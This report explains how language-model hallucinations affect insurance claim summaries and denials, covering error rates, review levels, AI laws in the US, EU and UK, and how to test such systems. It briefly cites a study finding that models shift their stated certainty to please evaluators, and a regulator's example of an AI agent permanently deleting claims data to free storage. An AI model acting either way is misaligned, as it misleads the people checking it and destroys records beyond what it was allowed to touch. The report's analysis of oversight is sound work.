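The best evidence that models merge details is the study of stroke summaries, in which most of the hallucinations from four models were mix-ups over the side of the body or the blood vessel.

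It is easy to get a model to fill a gap with a false answer. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. All three gave wrong expansions, and none asked for more context. In an earlier trial, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, although the prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it. Neither question came with a document, but a model filling in a claims form from an incomplete file is in much the same position, since it can either leave a field blank or enter something plausible.

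The legal study's question about a non-existent judge was a leading prompt, and the tool answered as if the judge existed. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) describes related findings that models adjust how certain they sound to match what an evaluator seems to prefer. Praising caution or confident brevity can change the mix of hedged answers and confident errors, even on equally difficult tasks. An adjuster who asks for "the evidence that this loss was gradual" may therefore get a worse summary than one who asks what caused the loss.

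### Whether hallucination is inevitable

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that fundamental limits and imperfect data guarantee some baseline rate of hallucination, and that grading answers only as right or wrong raises that rate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues instead that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain, but that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions cannot be answered.

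The claim that hallucination is inevitable holds for a calibrated base model, subject to the terms in the theorem, but not for every possible system. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". This program would never hallucinate, but it couldn't summarise a claim file.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the incentive explanation in *Incentives or Ontology?*, a direct reply to the 2025 preprint. They argue that a transformer, the design behind most current language models, only continues patterns in text. In their view, it must always produce something and has no internal representation of what it knows, so changing the rewards can alter the style of its answers but cannot remove the cause of hallucination. As evidence, they cite their earlier experiments with a "Licensing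 Oracle", an outside program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and blocks any answer that fails. They report that it prevented all false answers.

The strongest version of their argument looks wrong to the extent that it denies that models have any usable signal of uncertainty. In all but one case in the Nature experiment, models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But the signal is poor. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the SimpleQA questions in the ordinary test and still got more than half of the rest wrong. A model's ability to abstain is therefore not very reassuring, because it also has to abstain on the right questions.

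The Licensing Oracle doesn't settle the dispute either, because both sides accept that a system like this can avoid hallucination. Its store of verified facts can block false answers, much as the database does in Kalai and colleagues' example. Claims are harder because the only source on this burst pipe is the file, not a store of verified facts, and deciding whether the plumber's note supports a sentence requires interpretation.

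Abstention also prevents only some of the errors in a summary. If the file doesn't record how long the joint had been corroding, the model can write that the duration is unknown. But a summary that omits "suddenly" may contain no guess, in which case a rule to abstain when unsure wouldn't prevent the omission. If major omissions are as common in claim summaries as they were in the medical notes, even a model that always abstained when it should would leave many material errors for a reviewer to find.

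### Error rates for current models

Closed-book tests ask a model questions without giving it documents. One such test is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, which covers fields including business, health and law. In the current version, v1.1 from October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

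These hallucination rates are shares of the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, so a 4% rate doesn't mean that 4% of all answers were false. The benchmark's net score appears to be the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, which is the scoring rule above with a threshold of 0.5. If so, the published scores imply roughly the following shares of all questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Net score |
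|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but when it fails to give the right answer, it gives a wrong one about two-thirds of the time. With a 9-point penalty for each wrong answer, the same results would give Fable 5.1 a score of about −130 and Carbon +17. Argon's rate of wrong answers in such cases is low, but it isn't among the top three on net score, which implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

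For an insurer, these figures are most relevant to a chatbot that answers questions about cover from memory. They don't predict how often a model will misstate a file it has been given, and models could easily rank differently on that task. The questions are also deliberately hard. Artificial Analysis removed those that models had come to answer easily, which lowered most scores even though no model had become worse.

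Document-based tests are closer to claims work, but they tend not to measure hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis runs one on long, fragmented medical records of the kind that claims professionals review, and another on documents of up to 100,000 tokens. A model can fail such a task by omitting something, reasoning badly or inventing a fact, so a pass rate doesn't show how many false statements a reviewer would encounter. Artificial Analysis's strictest document test covers 120 legal tasks. Judges check each piece of work against the source documents, and work with even one material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. This is similar to checking a claim summary for material errors, although the tasks are legal.

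The 1.47% that Asgari and colleagues measured in medical notes is still a more relevant estimate of the error rate per sentence than any closed-book score. It describes models from 2025 or earlier working from transcripts of consultations, and it excludes omissions. An insurer that wants the equivalent figure for a 2026 model reading its own claim files will probably have to measure it.

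## How much review a use needs, and what the law requires

An insurer that has measured its model's error rate still has to decide how much checking to pay for. The 500 faulty summaries a month in the hypothetical caseload would do little harm if employees used them only to find documents, but a great deal if the text went straight into denial letters. The law specifies part of the review needed for some health insurance decisions but almost none for a burst-pipe claim, so the insurer needs its own procedure.

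### Setting the level of review

The procedure takes one use of the system at a time.

1. Name the decision that the output can influence. A claim summary recommends nothing, but an adjuster relies on it when deciding whether the policy covers the loss.
2. Describe the worst material error that could plausibly occur. In the pipe claim, leaving out "suddenly" could cost the policyholder $17,400.
3. Ask whether anyone could reverse the result, and who would have to notice first. The insurer can pay a wrongly refused claim later, but only if the policyholder hasn't given up.
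4. Establish how far the system acts before a person sees what it has done.
5. Find out whether the insurer can test the system itself, and whether it will know when the system changes.

The minimum level of review depends on how much harm an error could cause and how hard that harm would be to undo. It rises when the system acts with more autonomy, and also when the insurer can't test the system, because then nobody knows how often the worst error happens. A low average error rate is a weak reason to check less, since a summary can be 95% correct and still lead the insurer to refuse a claim it would otherwise have paid.

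These questions overlap with the five factors that Imsirovic of AM Best gave state regulators. According to the NAIC minutes, he said governance should be stronger when the stakes are higher, when the system is more autonomous, more opaque or changes faster, or when the insurer depends more on a third party. He did not say how much weight each factor should get, and AM Best has not made the factors part of its rating criteria.

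Reversibility isn't among the five, but it came up in the discussion. Gennady Stolyarov, a Nevada regulator, contrasted a chatbot that misinforms a customer, an error a person at the insurer can correct, with an AI agent that permanently deletes claims data to free storage space. The contrast is fair for the insurer as a business, but less so for a policyholder who believes the chatbot and never files a claim, because the error may never be corrected.

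The table applies the procedure to four uses, with the pipe claim as the test case.

| Use | Worst error | Reversing it | What the system does alone | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal search tool | Finds an exclusion from another edition of the policy | Easy if the employee opens the right policy | Finds and quotes passages | The employee opens the source, and someone checks a sample |
| Claim summary | Omits "suddenly" | Easy before the decision, harder afterwards | Selects the facts that the adjuster sees first | The adjuster checks the facts on which cover depends against the file |
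| Draft denial | Refuses $17,400 because of leakage that nobody reported | Depends on the policyholder disputing it | Writes the reasons but can't send them | A qualified person decides from the file and policy, then checks each reason |
| Automatic payment | Pays $13,800 because it misread the estimate as $14,800 | Easy once someone notices | Sets the amount and pays it | Payment limits, a separate check of the amount, a person for any reduction, and a sample of the rest |

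Automatic payments need the separate check because a model that misread the estimate would classify $13,800 as payment in full. If people reviewed only reduced payments, they would not see this one.

Results are also easier to explain in some of these uses than in others. A search tool can link to the passage it found, and a summary can cite a page for each statement, but neither can cite a page for what it left out. A draft denial consists mostly of reasons, so it may look the best explained even when those reasons repeat an earlier mistake.

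How fast a tool changes and how much the insurer relies on its supplier depend more on the product than on the use. If one supplier's model runs all four tools, one update changes all of them. The insurer could keep the search tool running while it retests, but it should probably suspend automatic payments, because any new error would take effect on the next claim. Imsirovic similarly said that the level of approval in agentic systems should depend on the action, since looking up information is different from changing cover or issuing a payment.

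The insurer also has to repeat the procedure when the use changes, even if the model doesn't. Imsirovic described tools that begin as pilots and gain users until the process around them no longer fits. For example, an adjuster who pastes the search tool's answer into a denial letter is now using the tool to draft denials. He also cited tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which frontier models attempted multistep cyberattacks. Increasing the models' token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by 59% with no retraining. The tests didn't involve claims, but they support his point that approving a model may not be the same as approving its deployment.

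### Why denials get stricter rules than approvals

Several American states let a model approve a request for treatment but not refuse one on its own. Senator Tina Orwall, who sponsored Washington's law, argues in *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (Washington Senate Democrats, 2026) that only physicians should be able to deny care because they have taken an oath to do no harm. No one in either chamber voted against the bill.

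A stronger argument is that wrong denials and wrong approvals harm different parties. A patient wrongly refused treatment may go without it and may not know that the refusal was a mistake. A wrong approval costs the insurer money, and the insurer has staff and data to look for such errors. Quick approvals also spare patients a wait. Even the National Health Law Program, an advocacy group worried about automated denials, accepts this in *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform*.

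But a rule aimed at denials doesn't cover the automatic payment of $13,800, which the insurer would record as an approval even though the policyholder is $3,600 short. The health insurance equivalent is downcoding, in which an insurer replaces the billing code on a claim with one that pays less. Physicians Practice's *AI is cutting your claims. A new Indiana law fights back* (2026) describes software that moves an office visit to a lower-paying code and leaves the medical practice with the loss. Indiana's law is unusual because it addresses downcoding directly.

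Delay is harder to regulate because it can happen without anyone deciding on it. A model can trigger a request for another document or route a claim to the fraud team, and the claim then waits. The laws in California, Washington and Iowa mention delay, while the Texas law applies to findings that care is not medically necessary or is experimental. The Texas law also exempts fraud detection, so a model could hold up a claim as suspicious without making a decision that the law restricts. Deadlines seem a better remedy, since they apply whatever the cause of the delay. Washington gives insurers three calendar days, excluding holidays, to decide a standard electronic request that contains the necessary information, and one day for an urgent one.

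A system that can only approve requests can still influence refusals. If it immediately approved 70 of every 100 requests, a physician would review the other 30 knowing that the system had not approved them, and might start by assuming that something was wrong with each one.

Suppose that, in the invented caseload, 1,000 of the 10,000 monthly claims were heading for denial and the 500 material errors were spread evenly across all claims. A reviewer who checked only the denials would see about 50 of those errors. In practice the reviewer would probably see a larger share, because errors that push a claim towards denial also send it to review. Most errors that only reduce a payment would still go unreviewed.

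Wrong approvals can also harm the recipient. An agency that pays a benefit by mistake may later demand the money back from someone who has already spent it. The case for checking approvals lightly is therefore weaker for public benefits than for medical treatment.

### Seven state laws compared

All the laws in the table concern health insurance. By October 2026, the laws in California, Texas, Washington and Indiana are in effect, along with the part of Iowa's law that limits AI. The Georgia and Utah laws take effect in January 2027.

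| Law | Who must review | What they must read | Must their judgement be independent? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | A licensed physician or health professional competent in the clinical issues | The provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances | Not in those words, but the tool may not supplant the provider's decision | 1 January 2025 |
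| Texas SB 815 | A licensed Texas doctor, under earlier law | Not specified in the new section | Not stated, but an automated system may not make a denial even partly | 1 January 2026, for plans issued or renewed from then |
| Washington SB 5395 | A licensed physician or health professional | The same material as in California | Not stated; AI may not be the sole means of denial | 11 June 2026 |
| Indiana HB 1271 | Any employee or contractor of the insurer | The patient's medical record | Not stated; an automated tool may not be the sole basis for downcoding | 1 July 2026 |
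| Iowa HF 2635 | A physician in a similar specialty, or a clinical peer if the requester is not a physician | Relevant medical records on appeal; not specified for the first decision | Not stated; AI may not be the sole basis | 1 July 2026 for the AI limit, 1 January 2027 for the reviewer rules |
| Georgia SB 444 | A qualified person, with a clinical peer taking part | Not specified in the AI clause | Partly: AI may not supersede the peer's judgement | 1 January 2027 |
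| Utah SB 319 | The person who makes the denial | More than another source's recommendation | Yes | 1 January 2027 |

Summaries of these laws often make them sound more alike than they are. The Kansas Legislative Research Department describes California's law as a ban on AI as the "sole means" of denying care. AGORA's unofficial copy of the law, *California SB 1120* (2024), has stricter wording. It bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity, and allows only a qualified clinician to decide what is medically necessary.

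Indiana General Assembly's *House Enrolled Act No. 1271* (2026) requires someone to review the record before an insurer downcodes a claim based on medical necessity. The reviewer need only be "an employee or contractor of the insurer", so a clerk with no medical training could apparently do it, although Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026), in *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*, report that the reviewer must be a healthcare professional. The requirement doesn't cover downcoding on other grounds, but a separate section forbids downcoding based solely on the diagnosis code.

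Texas legislators weakened the wording of their bill before passing it. An earlier version, Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815*, would have barred an automated system from suggesting a denial or assisting in one. The enacted version bars the system from making a denial "wholly or partly" and allows AI for administrative support. TAHP's *SB 815* (2025), a briefing from the health plans' trade association, notes that Texas law already reserved findings of medical necessity for a licensed doctor.

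It isn't clear how the Texas law applies to a model that summarises a patient's file. An insurer could call the summary administrative support, but if the doctor relied on it, the patient could reply that it partly made the denial. It helps the insurer that the legislature removed the word "support" from its definition of an automated decision system, leaving systems that "make, suggest, or recommend" conclusions. But a summary can come close to suggesting a conclusion, as the one in the pipe claim does.

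### "Not the sole basis" and "independent judgement"

A rule that AI may not be the sole basis for a denial is easy to satisfy. Suppose a doctor asks an insurer to approve a scan, and the insurer's criteria require the patient to have tried physiotherapy first. The patient tried it for six weeks without success, but an AI-generated summary leaves this out. The insurer's physician reads the summary, compares it with the criteria and refuses the scan. The insurer can say that AI wasn't the sole basis because the decision also rested on the criteria and the physician's view.

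A rule requiring independent judgement is stricter than a sole-basis rule because the physician has to reach their own conclusion. Utah's law requires independent judgement, according to National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026), and forbids relying solely on "recommendations from any other source". Approving a machine's recommended denial without further thought would seem to break this rule, but it could satisfy a sole-basis rule if a person's click counted as review.

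The two approaches also appear in bills that have not become law. Mondaq (2026) describes an Oklahoma bill that would require a qualified person to review each determination but would not require independent judgement. It contrasts this with two Pennsylvania bills, which would require a provider to examine the clinical records, document the assessment and exercise judgement independent of AI recommendations before an adverse decision. As of July 2026, Oklahoma's bill was still pending and Pennsylvania's House had tabled its version.

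Independent judgement wouldn't necessarily help the patient who needs the scan. The physician may have thought carefully, without any recommendation from the model, and still have refused the scan because the summary omitted the patient's physiotherapy. Utah's rule refers to recommendations, and a summary may not contain one. For generative AI, what the reviewer reads therefore seems at least as important as how independently the reviewer thinks.

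Washington's and California's laws are better on this point. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) requires the reviewer to consider the requesting provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the individual circumstances. An insurer might still argue that reading a summary of the history is enough. Indiana's reference to reviewing "the covered individual's medical record" makes that argument harder, though the person reading the record may not understand it. A Louisiana bill that died in May 2026 would have required both independent judgement and the signature of a physician who had "personally reviewed the medical record".

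Iowa focused more on the reviewer's qualifications. Iowa's *House File 2635* (2026) says that a physician who denies another physician's request must practise in the same or a similar specialty and have the expertise to treat the condition. Georgia requires only that a clinical peer "participates" in the review, and its AI clause does not define how much participation is enough. Another version of Georgia's *S. B. 444* also protected the peer's judgement, but its AI clause otherwise said only that AI must not be the sole basis for a denial. The wording that matches the enacted law requires the review to take place before the system issues a denial.

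### Claims that the state laws leave out

None of these seven laws would require a person to review the denial of the pipe claim, because they concern health cover. Even in health insurance, KFF notes that state laws on AI and utilisation review don't necessarily cover administrative decisions, such as whether a plan excludes a type of care. An insurer that refuses treatment as excluded may avoid the rules that would apply if it refused the same treatment as unnecessary. A generative model could easily misclassify treatment as excluded, since insurers use such models to read exclusions.

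Reviewer rules can also exclude other types of insurance that depend on medical evidence. Iowa's rules expressly exclude disability income insurance, workers' compensation and medical payments under car insurance.

Property and motor insurers remain subject to general claims law. State laws on unfair claims practices commonly forbid insurers to refuse payment without a reasonable investigation, and regulators' guidance on AI also applies to these insurers. A denial based on the faulty summary of the pipe claim could well fail that standard, because the plumber's note was in the file. But the duty to investigate reasonably doesn't specify who must read the note. Florida's House Bill 527 was more direct. It would have allowed AI in claims processing only as an assistive tool and prohibited decisions to pay or deny a claim based solely on AI. The bill died in committee in March 2026, according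 to Mondaq. Because it covered payments as well as denials, it would have addressed some of the underpayment problem, though it relied on the weak sole-basis test.

The largest gap in health insurance rules is for employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal law on workplace benefits, exempts these self-insured plans from most state insurance laws. Most workers with employer cover are in such plans, so even California's strict wording may not protect them. ERISA does require a "full and fair" review of claims, but KFF says no federal guidance explains what this means when an insurer or administrator uses AI. In one case, the Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of denying claims in bulk without considering each patient's medical need. The administrator settled and set up a compensation fund,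 which suggests the general standard has some force, although the case may not have involved AI.

Private Medicare Advantage plans provide Medicare, the public health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over. Under a federal rule that has applied since January 2024, these plans may use an algorithm to help with coverage decisions but must judge medical necessity from the individual patient's circumstances. A physician or other health professional with appropriate expertise must review any denial based on medical necessity. The rule doesn't use the phrase "independent judgement". Regulators proposed further safeguards for automated systems in November 2024 but left them out of the final rule for 2026. In Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, managed care plans must have "an individual" with suitable expertise decide on denials, but the federal rules don't mention AI.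 Washington State's legislature left Medicaid plans out of its new law but said it intended to include them as soon as feasible.

The state laws may not last in their present form. An executive order of December 2025 called for challenges to state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, and the Department of Justice set up a task force in January 2026 to bring them. The National Health Law Program argues that an executive order can't override state laws, which seems right, since that would normally take an act of Congress or a court ruling. The administration has asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws while preserving general consumer protection, and KFF considers it unclear whether that would override or preserve insurance rules. An older federal statute, the McCarran-Ferguson Act, gives the states some protection, because an act of Congress doesn't displace state insurance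 regulation unless it specifically relates to insurance. Meanwhile, the states have kept legislating, and Claims Journal's *As AI Laws Proliferate, Liability and Coverage Questions Multiply* (2026) reports that they adopted 280 of the more than 1,500 AI bills introduced by October.

### European rules on automated decisions

European data protection law covers the pipe claim as well as the scan, because it applies to decisions about people in any sector. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects if it is based solely on automated processing. Exceptions apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention,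 express a view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to health data.

The European rule allows human review to come later than the American health laws do. An insurer that fits the rule's contract exception can refuse a claim automatically and provide a human reviewer only if the policyholder asks. In Washington, a qualified person must act before a denial for lack of medical necessity takes effect. The European rule covers many more decisions, but it depends on people knowing that they can object.

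The word "solely" in Article 22 would leave a large loophole if any human signature were enough. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed that loophole in December 2023, in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for her. The referring German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a score and that the bank had made the decision. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could avoid Article 22 because it made no lending decision, and the bank could because its own step wasn't automated.

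The judgment could matter for claim summaries. If adjusters almost always refuse claims when the summary mentions leakage, the summary has much the same influence as SCHUFA's score. But the court considered a probability calculated by a separate company, whereas a summary is text that the insurer's own employee can compare with the file. It isn't settled whether a court would extend the reasoning to summaries. An insurer would have a stronger position if its records showed that adjusters departed from the summaries when the files justified it.

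Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. It specifically mentions automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

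These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include uses in insurance and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

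For insurance, Annex III lists only risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. On a plain reading, it leaves out claims handling, even for health insurance, and all uses in property and motor insurance. So a system that sets someone's life insurance premium would need Article 14 oversight, but one that refuses a death benefit might not. Annex III covers public benefits more broadly, including systems that public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services and to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

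EIOPA's opinion on AI governance and risk management, published in August 2025, fills some of the gap. It sets out for national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that the AI Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk, so it covers most claims tools. Insurers should assess the risk of each use and then choose proportionate measures, including human oversight, record-keeping and explanations. Imsirovic told the American regulators that his five factors were consistent with this approach. But the opinion creates no new legal duties and doesn't require a person to approve every denial, so an insurer still has to work out how closely an adjuster should check the summary of a burst-pipe claim.

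### The British test of meaningful human involvement

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22 with new rules on automated decisions, which took effect in February 2026. Under these rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations can make significant decisions this way more freely than before, provided they tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data, so a British insurer has more room to automate a pipe claim than an injury claim.

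The Act doesn't define "meaningful" in detail, though it requires organisations to consider how far a decision was reached through profiling. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, gave more practical guidance before the Act. It expects reviewers to weigh the system's recommendation, consider all the available input data, and have the authority and competence to reject the recommendation. It doesn't count routine acceptance as meaningful review.

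By that standard, an adjuster who has two minutes for the pipe claim and reads only the summary probably isn't meaningfully involved in the denial, even if the adjuster's name is on the letter. An adjuster who opens the plumber's note, sees the word "suddenly" and can pay the claim instead probably is meaningfully involved. An insurer would find it hard to show which happened if its system recorded only that someone clicked "approve".

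## Testing a system before it touches a claim

Before any adjuster relies on a summary, the insurer needs to measure how often the system makes material errors on the insurer's own files. The test has six steps.

1. Define the use and list its material errors. For the pipe claim, the list would include a missing or altered cause of loss, a wrong date or amount, and an exclusion that the policy doesn't contain.
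2. Draw past files at random from the kinds of claim the system will handle, then add rare and difficult ones as a separate group.
3. Have two experts write a reference answer for each file without seeing the model's output. For a summary, this is a list of the facts that bear on the decision, with page numbers.
4. Measure how often the experts agree, and settle their disputes.
5. Set the pass mark.
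6. Run the whole system on the files and grade each summary claim by claim against the reference answer.

The test has to use the scanner, search tool, prompt and model version that adjusters will use. If testers give the model the right policy by hand, it could pass even though the insurer's search tool would have supplied last year's wording. A single run can also miss an intermittent error. If "and leakage" had a 5% chance of appearing, as assumed in an earlier example, one run would miss it 95% of the time and 20 runs would still miss it 36% of the time. Difficult files are worth running repeatedly, but 20 summaries of the same burst pipe still count as one file.

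Closed files also contain information that nobody had when the claim was open, such as the denial letter. Gartner (2025), in *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus*, had this problem when training models to predict whether an outside reviewer would overturn a health insurer's denial. The case descriptions that regulators in New York and California publish often include the reviewer's finding. In 1,000 descriptions, Gartner marked the background a patient would have known before appealing, then trained a small model to extract such background from nearly 74,000 descriptions. In a test, about 8% of the text this model kept was not background, so some outcomes may have remained. An insurer can avoid this problem more easily by removing every document dated after the summary would have been written.

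### Writing reference answers without the model

If experts produce the reference answers by correcting the model's summary, the test can overstate how well the model performs. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this effect in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* with 410 online workers. Five workers labelled the themes in each of 200 excerpts from community conversations about Covid-19 and vaccination, and the majority view became the reference answer. The researchers graded GPT-4's labels with an F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of the right labels it found, and has a maximum of 1. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the answers of people who had worked unaided and 0.79 against the answers of people who had seen its suggestions.

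The suggestions didn't save time either. People who saw them as text took about 78 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 seconds for people who worked unaided, though part of the difference may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. The people who saw the text suggestions reported more confidence in their answers.

Claims experts may resist suggestions better than online workers do, and the amount on a repair estimate is much less subjective than the theme of a conversation. But deciding whether a note about a corroded joint describes a sudden loss takes some interpretation, so the same bias seems likely on the question that decides the pipe claim.

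Suggestions can also make the experts' agreement look better than it is, because two experts who agree after reading the same summary may only have made the same mistake. When the screen highlighted GPT-4's suggested labels in advance, the share of those labels that all five workers chose rose from 8% to 38%.

Even without the model's influence, a simple percentage can overstate agreement. Suppose two experts each classify the same 100 losses as sudden or gradual. Each calls 90 of them sudden, and they agree on 90 files. If they had picked labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on about 82. A common measure called kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, here (90 − 82)/(100 − 82), or 0.44. Kappa is more informative here because the experts agreed on only 5 of the 15 files that at least one of them called gradual.

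Lieberthal and colleagues had two pharmacists rate the model's output on ten measures for each of 20 claims. The pharmacists' weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.53. They differed by at least two points on a five-point scale in 38 of the 200 pairs of ratings, and these disagreements affected 17 of the claims. A third reviewer who could not see the first two ratings settled the disagreements, a procedure worth copying. However, the pharmacists rated answers the model had already given, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between answers written separately.

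If two experts disagree about the material facts in 10% of files, an insurer can't claim to have measured a 2% error rate until someone settles those disputes. When the file itself is ambiguous, the reference answer should record the conflict, and a summary that picks one side should fail.

### Why past decisions make a poor answer key

An insurer could test the system against the thousands of closed claims it has already decided, which would be much cheaper than paying experts. But if an adjuster overlooked "suddenly" and refused the pipe claim, the faulty summary would score higher than one that quoted the plumber correctly.

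Gartner's test data suggest that wrong decisions are common among disputed claims. Of 9,745 appeals, outside reviewers had upheld 5,177 denials and overturned 4,393, at least in part. The other 175 descriptions had too little detail to use. Without those, the overturn rate was about 46%. People probably appeal the denials that look most wrong to them, so the share of all denials that were wrong could be far lower.

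Appeal results are a better answer key than the insurer's own decisions, but Gartner does not treat them as correct. A reviewer's opinion, bias or financial incentives can affect the result, so the models predict what a reviewer is likely to do, not what the patient deserves. Overturned denials are still an excellent source of difficult test files, provided the experts answer them afresh.

A model can also match past practice closely when nobody has checked whether that practice was right. In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 2 million vehicle warranty claims to suggest a fix from the customer's complaint and the technician's diagnosis. Among 2,953 tyre claims that mentioned sidewall damage, technicians had recorded a repair instead of a replacement in only 4. The trained model suggested repair in 1, while two general models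 suggested it in 65 and 262. Matching the technicians was right here, because US safety guidance generally treats punctured sidewalls as beyond repair. If replacing those tyres had been a needless expense, the model would have learned to suggest it anyway.

### How many files to test

Suppose the experts grade 300 randomly chosen summaries and find no material errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 files would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Any higher rate would make a clean result even less likely, so 1% is the 95% upper bound. For n files without an error, the exact bound is:

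> 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is much weaker evidence about denials, where a mistake does the most harm. If 5% of the insurer's files are denials, the 300 contain only about 15. Finding no errors among 15 leaves an upper bound of about 18% on the error rate, so nearly one denial in five could rest on a faulty summary. Even at the 10% share assumed earlier for the invented caseload, the sample would contain about 30 denials and the bound would be 9.5%.

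| Files graded, no material errors found | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Denials therefore need their own sample. If they make up 5% of claims, the insurer would have to grade about 6,000 randomly drawn files to get 300 denials. Drawing 300 denials and 300 other claims takes a tenth of the work, but the insurer then has to weight the results by each group's share of all claims. If 3% of the denial summaries and 1% of the others had errors, the overall rate would be 1.1%, while pooling the two samples without weighting would give 2%.

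A test will usually find some errors. If it finds 6 in 300, the observed rate is 2%. The textbook interval, which relies on a normal approximation, runs from 0.4% to 3.6%, but *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against it for small tests. It fails most obviously when a test finds no errors, because the interval then has zero width and implies that the system is perfect. The Wilson interval avoids this problem and runs from 0.9% to 4.3%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared several methods on small evaluations and prefers Wilson's for pass-or-fail results. The more conservative Clopper-Pearson method gives 0.7% to 4.3%. For the invented caseload of 10,000 summaries a month, the Wilson interval means about 90 to 430 faulty summaries.

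These calculations hold only if the test files resemble future claims and the experts notice every error. An insurer learns much less from 300 claims from one storm than from 300 from a whole year. If the experts caught only 80% of the material errors, finding none in 300 files would leave a bound of about 1.2%.

The pass mark should take account of this uncertainty. An insurer might require the upper bound on the error rate for denials to be below 2%. With 300 denials, the system would pass with one material error and fail with two. A system with a true error rate of 1% would fail this test about four times in five. With 1,000 denials, the insurer could allow 12 errors, and the same system would pass about four times in five. If two experts each spent an hour on each file, the larger test would take 2,000 hours, or about a year's work for one full-time employee.

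Setting the pass mark beforehand removes the temptation to accept six errors because the launch date is close, or to decide afterwards that four of them weren't material. It also limits retries. A system with a true error rate of 2% has less than a 2% chance of passing the 300-file test by luck, but an insurer that tried 20 versions with that error rate on fresh samples would have about a 28% chance of seeing at least one pass. Adjusting the prompt until it passes on the same files is worse, because the prompt may then suit only those files. The insurer should tune the system on one set of files and leave the test set unused until the end.

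### Missing, contradictory and altered documents

A random sample may contain few files with problems that cause serious errors, so the testers should create some. They can take a file with a known answer, change one document, and check whether the summary changes as it should.

| Change to the pipe claim | What the summary should do |
|---|---|
| Remove the plumber's note | Report that the file does not establish the cause |
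| Add a second plumber's report describing months of dripping | Report both accounts and the conflict |
| Change "suddenly" to "slowly" in the note | Report a slow failure |
| Change the estimate from $18,400 to $14,800 | Use $14,800 throughout |
| Change the name of the plumber's firm | Change only the name |

The third test helps distinguish a model that reads the note from one that guesses. A model that describes every corroded joint as a gradual loss would pass this test but fail on the original note, so someone has to check both summaries.

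Testers should also degrade some documents. Lieberthal and colleagues say their synthetic files may not represent problems such as severe scanning errors, handwritten margin notes and documents in more than one language. Mo and colleagues removed badly degraded narratives from their real claims before training and testing. An insurer that did the same would measure performance only on the easy part of its workload. Results on the degraded files belong in a separate report because they show how the system fails, but not how often it will fail on ordinary claims.

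The same method can reveal whether the system treats groups of claimants differently. Testers can keep the facts of a claim fixed and change the policyholder's name, or replace a fluent statement with the same account from someone writing in a second language. The material facts in the summary should stay the same. This won't find every difference, because real claimants from different groups may also have different doctors, repair firms and paperwork. The insurer should therefore also compare error rates between groups on real files.

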